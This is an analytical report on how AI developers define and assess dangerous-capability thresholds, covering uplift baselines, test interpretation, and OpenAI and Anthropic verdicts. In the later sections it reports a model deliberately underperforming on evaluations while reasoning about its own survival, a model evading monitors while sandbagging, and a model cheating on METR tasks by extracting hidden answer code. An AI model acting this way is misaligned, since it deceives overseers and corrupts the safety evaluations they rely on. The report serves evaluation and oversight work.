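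### What AI lacks

First, there are too few cases. The lupus researchers had 2,271 patients whose diagnoses were already settled, and nearly half of them did not have the disease. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel profile only four systems. The 30 systems in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* all passed its agency criteria, so they include no negative examples for fitting a rule.

Four cases are far too few to determine the weights. If experts agreed that Claude and Waymo are agentic and that AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5 aren't, equal weights with a cut-off of 0.6 would reproduce their verdicts. So would efficacy alone with the same cut-off, or goal complexity alone with a cut-off of 0.7. The three rules would give different verdicts on new systems, such as a simple robot that can move heavy objects but pursues only one goal.

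AI safety also lacks independent verdicts against which to fit a scoring rule. The experts who judged the lupus cases didn't know how the proposed rule would score them, and they could use evidence such as kidney biopsies. Even so, *Why is it so difficult to understand why we don't understand* argues that the process is partly circular, because experts chose the criteria by intuition and then tested them against a disease that experts had defined. The problem is worse for "agentic", because there is no test comparable to a biopsy, and a panel's verdicts would depend on which of the competing definitions its members already held.

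Finally, AI systems change faster than diseases. The lupus rule had been in use for six years before some of these later checks, but the disease had stayed much the same. Weights fitted to one year's chat assistants may not suit the next year's agents, so a fitted rule for AI would need new cases regularly.

The method would be more practical if it were used to answer a narrower question, such as which of a company's AI installations should need human approval before acting. The company could describe a few hundred of them and put that question to engineers who haven't seen the scoring rule. It could fit the weights to half of the answers, test them on the rest, and then check the verdicts against later incidents. This would show the company how often the score was wrong, though it would not settle what "agentic" means.

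## How developers define a dangerous capability

The companies that build the most capable AI models define dangerous capabilities in practice as those that call for stronger safeguards. They publish capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which those safeguards should apply. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by Toby Shevlane and colleagues, gave an early list of candidates. It named nine abilities that could help to cause harm on an extreme scale, including cyber-attack, deception, manipulation, acquiring weapons and building other AI systems. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 developers, most of which now set such thresholds.

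### Dangerous in whose hands?

Dangerous models can't be identified from a list of abilities alone, because the danger also depends on the user, what that user could do anyway, and society's defences. A model's laboratory advice may help a student a lot but add nothing for a virologist who already knows the steps. Even the student gains little if a textbook gives the same advice, and any resulting outbreak does less damage where doctors have a vaccine.

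Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) takes defences into account when recommending how closely developers should guard a model's weights. Google considers defences against some biological and similar threats hard to build. For cyber-attacks, it expects automated defence and social adaptation to help, and concludes that the most expensive security is probably not worth the cost.

One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explicitly depends on how people use a model. It covers systems with a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge, but only if people rely on them heavily and give them extensive access to sensitive assets. A model could therefore meet this threshold when an AI company uses it to train successor models but not when a shop uses it to answer customers.

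The developers also disagree about which abilities belong on the list. Google has what it calls an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* moved persuasion out of the company's framework and left it to other policies, such as limits on political campaigning. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for manipulation or cyber-attacks.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has explicit criteria for choosing which risks to track:

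- The ability must offer a plausible route to severe harm.
- Testers must be able to measure it.
- The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- The harm must be "net new", meaning that people could not have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021.
- The harm must be immediate, or impossible to remedy.

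According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a capability has to meet all five criteria. Biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement currently do. OpenAI puts others, including a model's ability to copy itself and to underperform deliberately in tests, on a separate research list while it works on threat models and evaluations for them.

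Under an "all required" rule, an ability can be left off the main list because nobody knows how to measure it. This is reasonable for a threshold, since a developer cannot act on a test that doesn't exist. But the abilities on the research list aren't necessarily less dangerous. A model's ability to hide what it can do, for example, would make every other test less trustworthy.

### The working terms of a threshold

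A threshold for misuse has to specify who gets help, how much help they get, compared with what baseline, and towards what harm. The table lists these terms for biological and chemical weapons, with each developer's lower level first. Google's thresholds also cover radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Threshold | Who gets help | Compared with | How much | Towards what harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
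| Google, tracked level | Actors with low to medium resources | A world without generative AI | Enough to create a "material risk" of attacks | Significant but not severe |
| Google, critical level | The same | The same | Enough to add expected harm | Severe |
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Not stated | The model can "significantly help" | Weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage |
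| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | The best AI models of 2023 | The model can replace a world-leading specialist | New weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19, or more |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | The tools available in 2021 | "Meaningful" help, enough to create the threat | Known biological or chemical threats |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model does the work itself | Not stated | Enough to develop the threat, or to complete the whole process unaided | A highly dangerous new threat, or a regulated one made without human help |

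Anthropic calls its two thresholds CB-1 and CB-2 elsewhere. Google calls its higher thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It added the lower Tracked Capability Levels in April 2026 to capture risks that are serious but not severe.

The two upper levels in the table both concern new weapons. Under OpenAI's general rule, a High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical one could open unprecedented routes. Google has no separate level for new weapons, so a model that helped an amateur with a known poison and one that helped design a new disease could both reach its critical level.

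The consequences of a High rating also differ by category. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 framework, a High rating in biology requires tighter security and, for models released to outsiders, safeguards against misuse, while a High rating in AI self-improvement requires only the security controls. OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical ratings when it published the 2025 framework.

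Google's phrase "additional expected harm" suggests a calculation. In simplified form,

additional expected harm = *n* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *h*,

where *n* is the number of groups that attempt an attack each year, *p*₀ and *p*₁ are each group's chances of success without and with the model, and *h* is the harm a successful attack would do. Suppose ten groups try, the model raises each one's chance from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent, and a success would kill 100,000 people. The additional expected harm is 10 × 0.004 × 100,000 = 4,000 deaths a year. If a vaccine cut the deaths from one attack to 25,000, the figure would fall to 1,000, although the model had not changed at all.

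Even if everyone agrees on the numbers, Google's wording can be read in more than one way. It refers to additional expected harm "at severe scale". Suppose severe harm begins at 10,000 deaths. On one reading, the expected harm itself must be severe, and 4,000 expected deaths is too few. On another, the model only has to make a severe event more likely, which it does, because a single attack would kill 100,000 people. The second reading would put far more models over the threshold.

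### Uplift and its baseline

Uplift is how much a model improves a person's performance on a task over a stated baseline. It can be measured as the difference *p*₁ − *p*₀ or the ratio *p*₁/*p*₀. A rise from 1 to 5 per cent is a smaller difference than a rise from 50 to 60 per cent (4 points against 10) but a larger ratio (5 against 1.2). The thresholds in the table don't specify which measure to use.

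The baseline can matter more than the measure. Suppose novices complete a dangerous task 5 per cent of the time without AI, and the best model of each year from 2023 to 2026 raises that rate by five points, to 25 per cent in 2026. The 2026 model then has an uplift of 20 points over no AI, 15 over the best 2023 model and 5 over the best 2025 model. If ten points counted as significant, the 2026 model would cross the threshold under either of the first two baselines. But no model in the series would cross it when compared with the previous year's best, even though novices had become five times as likely to succeed.

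This is the main argument for fixing the baseline at a date, as OpenAI does with 2021 and Anthropic does with 2023 for novel weapons. But testers can't fully recreate the conditions of 2021, so they have to approximate them, perhaps by giving volunteers a search engine and no chatbot. The result is also a poor measure of the effect of one company's decision. If three rivals already offer the same dangerous help, withholding a fourth model may change almost nothing.

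Google deals with this second problem when it decides whether it can release a model that has crossed a threshold. The thresholds use a baseline without generative AI, but at this later step Google may consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. Anthropic permits similar arguments about marginal risk, meaning the risk its models add to what other companies' models already pose. If such an argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. The board's approval is a useful check, but a company can still justify a release by citing a careless competitor, and that competitor can then cite the company's release to justify its own.

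Some thresholds don't measure uplift, because they concern what a model can do on its own. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026 when the company first assigned a model to the Critical level for cybersecurity, restates that level in plain words. With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Testers can check this without a control group, but whether the ability is dangerous still depends on the systems' defences. If the systems' owners improved those defences enough, a model could drop below the threshold without changing.

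### The degree words

Each threshold includes at least one word that refers to an amount without specifying it. The table lists some of these words and the information a rater would need to apply them.

| Wording | Threshold | What a rater would need |
|---|---|---|
| "significantly help" | Anthropic, non-novel weapons | A task, a baseline, and the smallest rise in success that counts |
| "serious potential" for "catastrophic" damage | Anthropic, non-novel weapons | A minimum probability, and an amount of damage |
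| "meaningful" help | OpenAI, High, biology | The smallest rise in success that counts, and a substitute for the tools of 2021 |
| "low to medium resourced" | Google, both levels | Upper limits on money, staff and equipment |
| "significant" and "severe" harm | Google, both levels | A boundary between the two, in deaths or money |
| "systematically and substantially" change beliefs | Google, manipulation | A size of change, how long it must last, and the share of people affected |
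| "many well-protected systems" | OpenAI, Critical, cybersecurity | A list of systems, and the number a model must break into |

Google's weapons thresholds also refer to "reference scenarios", which its framework does not describe. An outsider would need these scenarios before any of the numbers, because help with one step of a plan may be useless for another. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis", because the science of AI risk assessment is still developing. Anthropic deliberately leaves "catastrophic risk" vague. It uses the term in its plain meaning and has separate documents to address laws that define it with specific numbers.

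A developer can make a threshold less vague without setting a numerical test, as Anthropic did with its threshold for novel weapons. The company revised it in May 2026, and footnotes now explain most of its degree words. For example, a "well-resourced team" is a programme with millions of dollars and support from people who recently earned doctorates at top international universities. The "small number" of specialists whom the model could replace means something like hundreds. These footnotes work like reference cases, so two raters would at least imagine the same team and the same sort of weapon, though they could still disagree about whether a model replaces a leading specialist.

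Google's tracked level for stealth and situational awareness applies when the company "cannot rule out" that a model could significantly undermine human control, so a model meets it even when the evidence is inconclusive. Most of the other thresholds describe what a model can do but do not specify whether a rater who is 40 per cent sure should answer yes.

### When AI speeds up AI research

The thresholds for automating AI research contain more numbers, and Anthropic has revised its threshold twice in 2026. A model can cross it by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or through a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which the policy defines as double the usual rate.

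Doubling the rate here means making as much progress in one year as the old rate would produce in two. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, together they produce a ninefold gain. At double the rate, the gain is 9 × 9 = 81-fold, not 18-fold. In general, if normal progress multiplies capability-relevant resources by *g* each year, the threshold is *g*². Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the input need not produce twice the progress.

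The rate must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions and the fastest extended rate it has seen without them, over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation explains much of the acceleration and that progress is likely to speed up further.

Anthropic tightened this wording in July 2026 to exclude cases where AI only offsets a slowdown. Suppose chips become scarce, and progress would fall from ninefold to threefold a year without AI tools, but the tools keep it at ninefold. AI has then doubled the rate of progress, since a ninefold gain equals two successive threefold gains, but an outside observer would see no acceleration. Anthropic excludes this case because it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend that depends on AI may continue without accelerating. Anthropic concedes in the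 changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

A rater would still need a measure of "aggregate capabilities" on which equal steps represent equal progress. The policy's example uses computing power and algorithms, which are inputs to capability. The same year of research could look like a slowdown on a test with a maximum score of 100 per cent.

Google splits the same idea into two levels. A model reaches the first if Google or others have used it to accelerate AI development and progress has sped up "substantially" from historical rates. This condition is met only after the speed-up has happened, which limits its use as a warning. A model reaches the second if it can fully automate the work of "any team" of Google's AI capability researchers at roughly comparable cost. If "any" means "at least one", automating the easiest team's work would be enough. If it means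 "every", the level is close to Anthropic's full replacement, though it allows less expense.

A model reaches OpenAI's High level if its effect is equivalent to giving each OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with their situation in 2024. One way to reach the Critical level is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, sustaining that pace for several months. By these definitions, a sustained threefold acceleration caused by AI would cross Anthropic's threshold but would be too slow to reach OpenAI's Critical level in this way. Google would have to judge whether the acceleration was "substantial", the term used in its definition.

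### Grading the frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. They gave quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores.

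Anthropic had the highest total score, at 34 per cent, and Cohere had the lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the best competitor on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. On risk analysis and evaluation, which covers thresholds, it would have scored 39 per cent, the lowest of the four groups. Copying competitors would therefore help less with thresholds than with governance, where the score would be 75 per cent.

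Stelling and colleagues wanted companies to state the maximum risk they would accept, as a probability and a severity of harm, and to tie it to measurable indicators. A given test result on an indicator would then require a given standard of protection. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining the risk it would tolerate. Companies often defined thresholds with words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without any measurable condition, quantitative or qualitative.

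These percentages measure written commitments, which a company may exceed or ignore in practice, rather than how safe the companies are. The graders looked for the presence of commitments more than their quality. Stelling and colleagues also accept that low scores may be natural in a field this young. Because the totals are weighted sums, a high score on one criterion can offset low scores on others. For example, Anthropic scored 75 per cent for documenting the role of an executive in charge of risk, where the median was zero, and this raised its total without making any threshold clearer.

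Some of the grades are also out of date. Anthropic completely rewrote its policy in February 2026 and had reached version 3.4 by July, so its grade of 34 per cent applies to a version no longer in force. Google replaced its framework with version 3.1 in April 2026. OpenAI's text dates from April 2025, but in August Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting it. The new versions might score higher or lower. Anthropic's, for example, now explains more of its terms, but it has replaced lists of required safeguards for future models with a requirement for a "strong argument" that those models are safe.

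### How exact should a threshold be?

Stelling and colleagues object to vague thresholds mainly because outsiders can't use them to predict what a company will do, or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word. The company interprets its own wording. At Anthropic, for instance, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether its safeguards are adequate. A company under commercial pressure can decide that a model's help is not quite "significant", and nobody can prove it wrong. California can now fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, but a violation is hard to establish if the framework never specified how much help counts as significant.

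Anthropic's experience is the best argument on the other side. Its first policy, in 2023, had a threshold for autonomous replication, the ability of a model to copy itself and keep itself running. A year later the company decided that this ability, at the level it had chosen, did not require stronger safeguards, and turned the threshold into a checkpoint for further testing. It also stopped specifying tests in advance, because they might miss new risks or set off alarms too early, and because its most accurate tests kept changing. A critic could reply that a company would give the same reasons if it found its own rule inconvenient, though the published changelog at least lets readers see that the rule changed.

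A badly placed threshold used to have greater consequences. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts, Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic now treats its industry-wide recommendations as goals that it cannot commit to meeting alone, and promises delays only in particular circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the change, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic expected that the move away from "hard commitments" would upset some people. A more precise threshold would not fully answer them, because a company can know exactly when a model has crossed it and still have promised to do very little in response.

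A recent OpenAI proposal shows the opposite danger, that of a precise number which measures the wrong thing. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company suggested basing shared limits on AI capability on perplexity, in combination with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*),

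where *pᵢ* is the probability that the model gave to the *i*th word (or fragment of a word) that actually came next, and *N* is the number of words. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and a better predictor has a lower one.

The formula contains no degree words to argue about, but it also doesn't specify a user, baseline or harm. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Two models could therefore have the same perplexity even if one was much better at breaking into computers. He also said that figures from different laboratories are hard to compare. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, which come from its internal code. An exact perplexity threshold could leave the developer with as much discretion as a vague one.

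A developer can combine the two approaches by using an exact test as an early trigger and leaving the final decision to judgement. Google does something like this with "alert thresholds", which it sets slightly below its critical levels and may base on test results. When a model reaches one, Google assesses it more closely, with outside experts if needed. But if Google concludes that the model is still far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable, it may move the alert threshold. An outsider could check that change only if Google published the old threshold, the new one and the model's result.

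## Assigning a model to a danger level from test results

After defining a capability threshold, a developer must decide which of its models reach that threshold. Asking a volunteer to build a weapon would be too dangerous, so developers rely on safer tests and on judgements about what the results mean.

### From test scores to a verdict

A system card is the safety report a developer publishes with a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains how the company judged whether its new model could give novices meaningful help with known biological threats, which would put it at the High level.

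OpenAI began by choosing proxy tasks, which are safe tasks that need some of the same abilities as the dangerous one. It assumed that a lack of practical laboratory skill is one of a novice's main obstacles, so it gave Astra four sets of questions about practical know-how and experiments that had gone wrong. No novices take part in these tests, so the results apply to them only if a model that answers such questions well can also guide a beginner through the physical work.

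The testers then tried different prompts and different software around the model to bring out its best performance, a step they call elicitation. But a model can also score badly because its developer trained it to refuse dangerous requests, so OpenAI reports a second score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. OpenAI compares the results with benchmarks based on human experts.

| Question set | Astra's score, % | Score with refusals counted as correct, % | Expert benchmark, % |
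|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems | 55.8 | 63.1 | 31 |
| Faults in published procedures | 41.4 | 45.4 | 54 |
| Practical know-how | 63.3 | 90.0 | 80 |
| Faults in unpublished procedures | 48.4 | 63.5 | 36.4 |

The choice of benchmark can decide the result. For the published procedures, OpenAI used a score that only about one expert in five exceeds. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) also gives the median expert's score on that test, 42 per cent. Astra's adjusted score is above the median but below the benchmark OpenAI used. The benchmark for the unpublished procedures comes from only 12 experts, so two or three people's scores largely determine it.

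Astra exceeded three of the four benchmarks when refusals were counted as correct. OpenAI decided, as a precaution, to treat Astra as High after considering this result alongside outside tests, earlier laboratory studies and experts' attempts to get harmful help from the model. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, oversees such assessments and recommends safeguards.

The scores for practical know-how correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers out of 60. Astra falls below the 80 per cent benchmark if refusals count as wrong, and passes if they count as correct. SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its own scores, which here would give 38/44, or 86 per cent. OpenAI's rule of counting refusals as correct gives an upper limit, since Astra would probably have got some of the refused questions wrong. An upper limit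 can show that a model lacks an ability, but not that it has one.

### Ruling in and ruling out

To place a model at a danger level, testers have to show that it can do what the threshold describes, and one convincing demonstration may be enough. Showing that a model falls below the threshold is harder, because failing a test doesn't prove that it lacks the capability. OpenAI describes its test results as "a lower bound on potential capabilities", because better prompts, more time or further training might improve performance.

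A failed test is therefore good evidence of safety only if a dangerous model would probably have passed. Suppose testers start with a probability *q* that a model has a dangerous ability. If *m* is the chance that a model with the ability fails the tests, and *f* is the chance that a model without it fails, then after a failure the probability is

*P* = *qm* / (*qm* + (1 − *q*)*f*).

Suppose the probability that a model is dangerous before testing, *q*, is 0.3, and the probability that a non-dangerous model fails the capability test, *f*, is 0.9. If a dangerous model would fail only 5 per cent of the time, a failure lowers the probability that the model is dangerous from 30 per cent to about 2 per cent. If a dangerous model would fail 60 per cent of the time, because it was holding back or had the wrong tools, a failure lowers that probability only to about 22 per cent.

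The tests also have to be hard enough that models without the ability fail them. Otherwise every model passes, and the developer can't use the results to show that any model is safe. But a test harder than the real attack is no better, because a dangerous model could fail it too.

OpenAI faced this problem when it ruled out the Critical level for Astra in biology. Astra scored below the threshold on all four tests of biological design, and for three of them OpenAI also reports results for a version without the usual refusals. OpenAI says most of these thresholds are difficult to set. It relied partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it expects to revise the thresholds. If the experts set a threshold too high, a dangerous model could still score below it.

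A low score can also point to a fault in the test. On one design test that OpenAI has since retired, the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6 per cent and Astra scored 0. A version of Astra without the usual refusals also scored 0, so refusals can't explain the drop. OpenAI retired the test partly because a variable name had revealed to some interim versions of the model how many answers were correct. That leak should have raised scores, so it doesn't explain the drop either.

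Testers also need some assurance that the model tried to do well. Apollo Research, which tested GPT-5.3-Codex for OpenAI, found that the model sometimes deliberately did badly on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases it reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding limits on its deployment. OpenAI later found that when testers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could underperform without the monitors detecting it. This weakens any argument that the monitors would have caught Astra underperforming in its biology tests, though it doesn't show that Astra did so.

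Some lack of effort is easier to correct. When the security company Irregular tested GPT-5.3-Codex, the model sometimes gave up or asked for hints, contrary to its instructions. The testers resumed the session and made the model continue. Otherwise, they would have recorded some failures that were weak evidence of what the model could do.

### OpenAI's cyber verdicts in 2026

OpenAI had described an earlier coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, as very capable in cybersecurity but below its High threshold. On 5 February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the threshold, but could not rule it out.

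The verdict was based on three "canary" tests, each tied to a skill that OpenAI had found in past attacks that caused severe harm. One uses professional-level hacking puzzles. Another, CVE-Bench, measures how consistently a model exploits real flaws in web applications. The third, Cyber Range, requires a model to carry out multi-stage attacks on simulated networks.

OpenAI called success on all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating, so failing any one could rule a model out. Passing all three is not enough because the puzzles test isolated skills, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and the simulated networks have no defenders who might notice an intruder and respond.

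GPT-5.3-Codex matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on the puzzles. It passed 12 of the 15 network scenarios, while GPT-5.2-Codex passed 8. One success in 16 attempts counted as a pass. On CVE-Bench, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87 per cent. OpenAI had earlier judged GPT-5.2-Codex too inconsistent for a High rating. If OpenAI based that judgement on CVE-Bench, about three successful attempts out of 102 separated the two models.

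In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.3-Codex did better than GPT-5.2-Codex at simulated network attacks (86 per cent against 68) but slightly worse at finding and exploiting flaws (72 against 75). It solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, which tests planning and carrying out longer attacks. That was some evidence against a High rating, but OpenAI applied the stronger safeguards anyway.

The next verdict came with much less public evidence. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, said the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which was still in development. It cited internal evaluations from the preceding few days and expert assessments but included no scores, so outsiders had no way to judge whether OpenAI's concern was justified.

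OpenAI requires safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as before release. After the announcement, the company therefore immediately paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) referred to "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold.

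On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra did meet it, and this time described the evidence. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of these flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed ones. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on the new test and used two previously unknown flaws during it.

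The most direct evidence came from attacks on real software in a laboratory. Experts supervised Astra for safety but could not give it ideas or steer its research. According to the system card of 3 September, the model broke out of a browser's protective sandbox after 29 hours. The experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of its normal protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

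This is much better evidence that a model meets the threshold than a high score on a set of puzzles. But the threshold requires success against "many" hardened systems, or entirely new strategies for attacking hardened targets, and OpenAI's own demonstrations cover only one browser and one operating system. Irregular reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target. The two sets of testers may have used different standards for "hardened". Outsiders can't easily check, because OpenAI withheld product names and technical details to protect users whose systems still have the flaws.

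### "Cannot rule out" as a third verdict

Developers can find that a model reaches a threshold, find that it doesn't, or say that they can't rule it out. In the third case, they may apply the same safeguards as if the model had reached it. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4, before OpenAI's cyber verdicts. In the tests behind the model's *System card* (2025), Anthropic could not rule out the level of uplift that called for its ASL-3 safeguards, a stricter set of protections, so it released the model with them.

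The argument for a precautionary verdict is that the two possible mistakes have different costs. Suppose unnecessary safeguards cost *C*, for example because they block legitimate security work, and leaving out necessary ones costs *L*. If *p* is the probability that the model reaches the threshold, safeguards are worthwhile when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

If *L* is 19 times *C*, the cut-off is 5 per cent. In the earlier example, the model failed both the well-run and the badly run tests. The chance of danger was 2 per cent after the well-run tests, so the developer could release the model without the extra safeguards, but 22 per cent after the badly run tests, so the developer should apply them.

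"Cannot rule out" still needs its own cut-off. Read literally, it applies to every model, since no test reduces the probability of a dangerous capability to zero. OpenAI's canary tests gave the phrase a fairly definite meaning in February, because a model that failed one of them could be ruled out. The August announcement included no comparable rule.

People also tend to read "we can't rule it out" as a yes. Fortune (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity, although the company's document was much more careful. A reader who sees only the level can't tell whether the developer showed that the model has the ability or only failed to rule it out. Publishing the level as "High, as a precaution" in the second case would make the difference clear.

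A "cannot rule out" verdict can also last a long time. Astra's Critical rating in cybersecurity went from "cannot rule out" to a positive finding in 25 days. But in biology, OpenAI treated its GPT-5 models as High and still describes the same rating for Astra as precautionary, though it says laboratory studies might eventually change it. A lasting precautionary rating does no harm to safety while the safeguards stay in place, but it gives a developer little reason to run an expensive study, since a positive result would change nothing and a negative one might not be convincing.

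### Anthropic's verdicts on biological and chemical weapons

In September 2026 Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 did not reach CB-2, its higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which concerns new weapons. That leaves the model at CB-1, which concerns known ones. In July Anthropic had reached the same two conclusions about Claude Opus 5, saying that it would "treat" the model as having CB-1 capabilities. With this wording, as with OpenAI's in February, the company commits to a response without claiming to have proved that the model has the capabilities.

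Anthropic's decision in June that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold is harder to support. Anthropic called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that the model, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A year earlier, when it had doubts about Claude Opus 4, it applied the safeguards for the higher level. When the evidence is inconclusive, the level assigned can therefore depend on which answer the developer adopts by default.

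The wording of the threshold also mattered. In May, Anthropic had changed the CB-2 requirement from being able to significantly help to being able to replace scarce specialists. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, objected that the new threshold is strictly harder to reach and that Anthropic was wrong to call the change a clarification. Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 supports his point, since a model that significantly helps well-resourced attackers might well have met the old threshold. Anthropic could reply that the new wording better describes what stands between such attackers and a new weapon, but Mowshowitz doubts that a shortage of specialists is the only obstacle that matters.

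MCNAIR, which reviewed the CB-2 decision for the later Claude Mythos 5.1, noted that Anthropic depends on evaluations that need a lot of human work. The newest automated CB-2 test it knew of dated from May. Studies with human experts are probably closer to the real threat than automated questions, but they are hard to repeat for every release.

Anthropic sometimes shortens the process by comparing a new model with one it has already assessed. For example, it reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 is less capable than Opus 5.5 on most of its tests. This comparison is sensible as long as the new model is no better at the dangerous task itself, since a model could be weaker on most tests but stronger at that task. Any mistake in assessing the reference model also carries over to the new one.

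### A laboratory trial with novices

Question sets can't show whether a model helps a beginner do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial that tested this with 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. All could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

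The participants worked without guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that stand in for a workflow with both beneficial and dangerous uses. Staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks.

So few people finished that the researchers also combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, but the 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a moderate reduction and more than a doubling. They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance. Another sign of a benefit is that, for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, more people in the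 AI group reached the step.

These results don't clearly show whether the models meet a threshold of "meaningful" uplift, and Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on what counts as meaningful for novices. If success has to become 1.2 times as likely, the best estimate is above the threshold, but the interval extends well below it. If success has to double, the best estimate is too low, but the interval includes a doubling. The interval excludes only a demanding threshold, such as a threefold increase, and only for these models and users.

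The similar completion rates don't show that the models were useless either. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but the rate without AI was only 6.6 per cent. At that rate, a trial of this size had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the completion rate to about 12 per cent. A biosecurity official might consider that increase very meaningful. The trial would have missed even a tripling of the odds about a quarter of the time.

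The trial may understate what AI can do for a determined person. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and the trial predates the models of 2026. But people who used the models more did no better on the one task where the researchers tested this, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. The researchers also supplied the materials and divided the work into separate tasks, which made it easier than a real project. They warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

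Of the three verdicts a developer can choose, the trial best supports "cannot rule out". It is evidence against very large uplift in 2025, and it shows that a model's success on expert questions can greatly overstate how much it helps a beginner.

### One set of results, three time horizons

A numerical measure seems to avoid arguments about words such as "meaningful". One widely used example is the 50 per cent time horizon from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. It is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

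In June 2026, METR (2026) reported three values for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

| How METR scores a cheating attempt | Time horizon, hours | 95% interval, hours |
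|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual rule | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Left out of the data | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| As a success | Over 270 | – |

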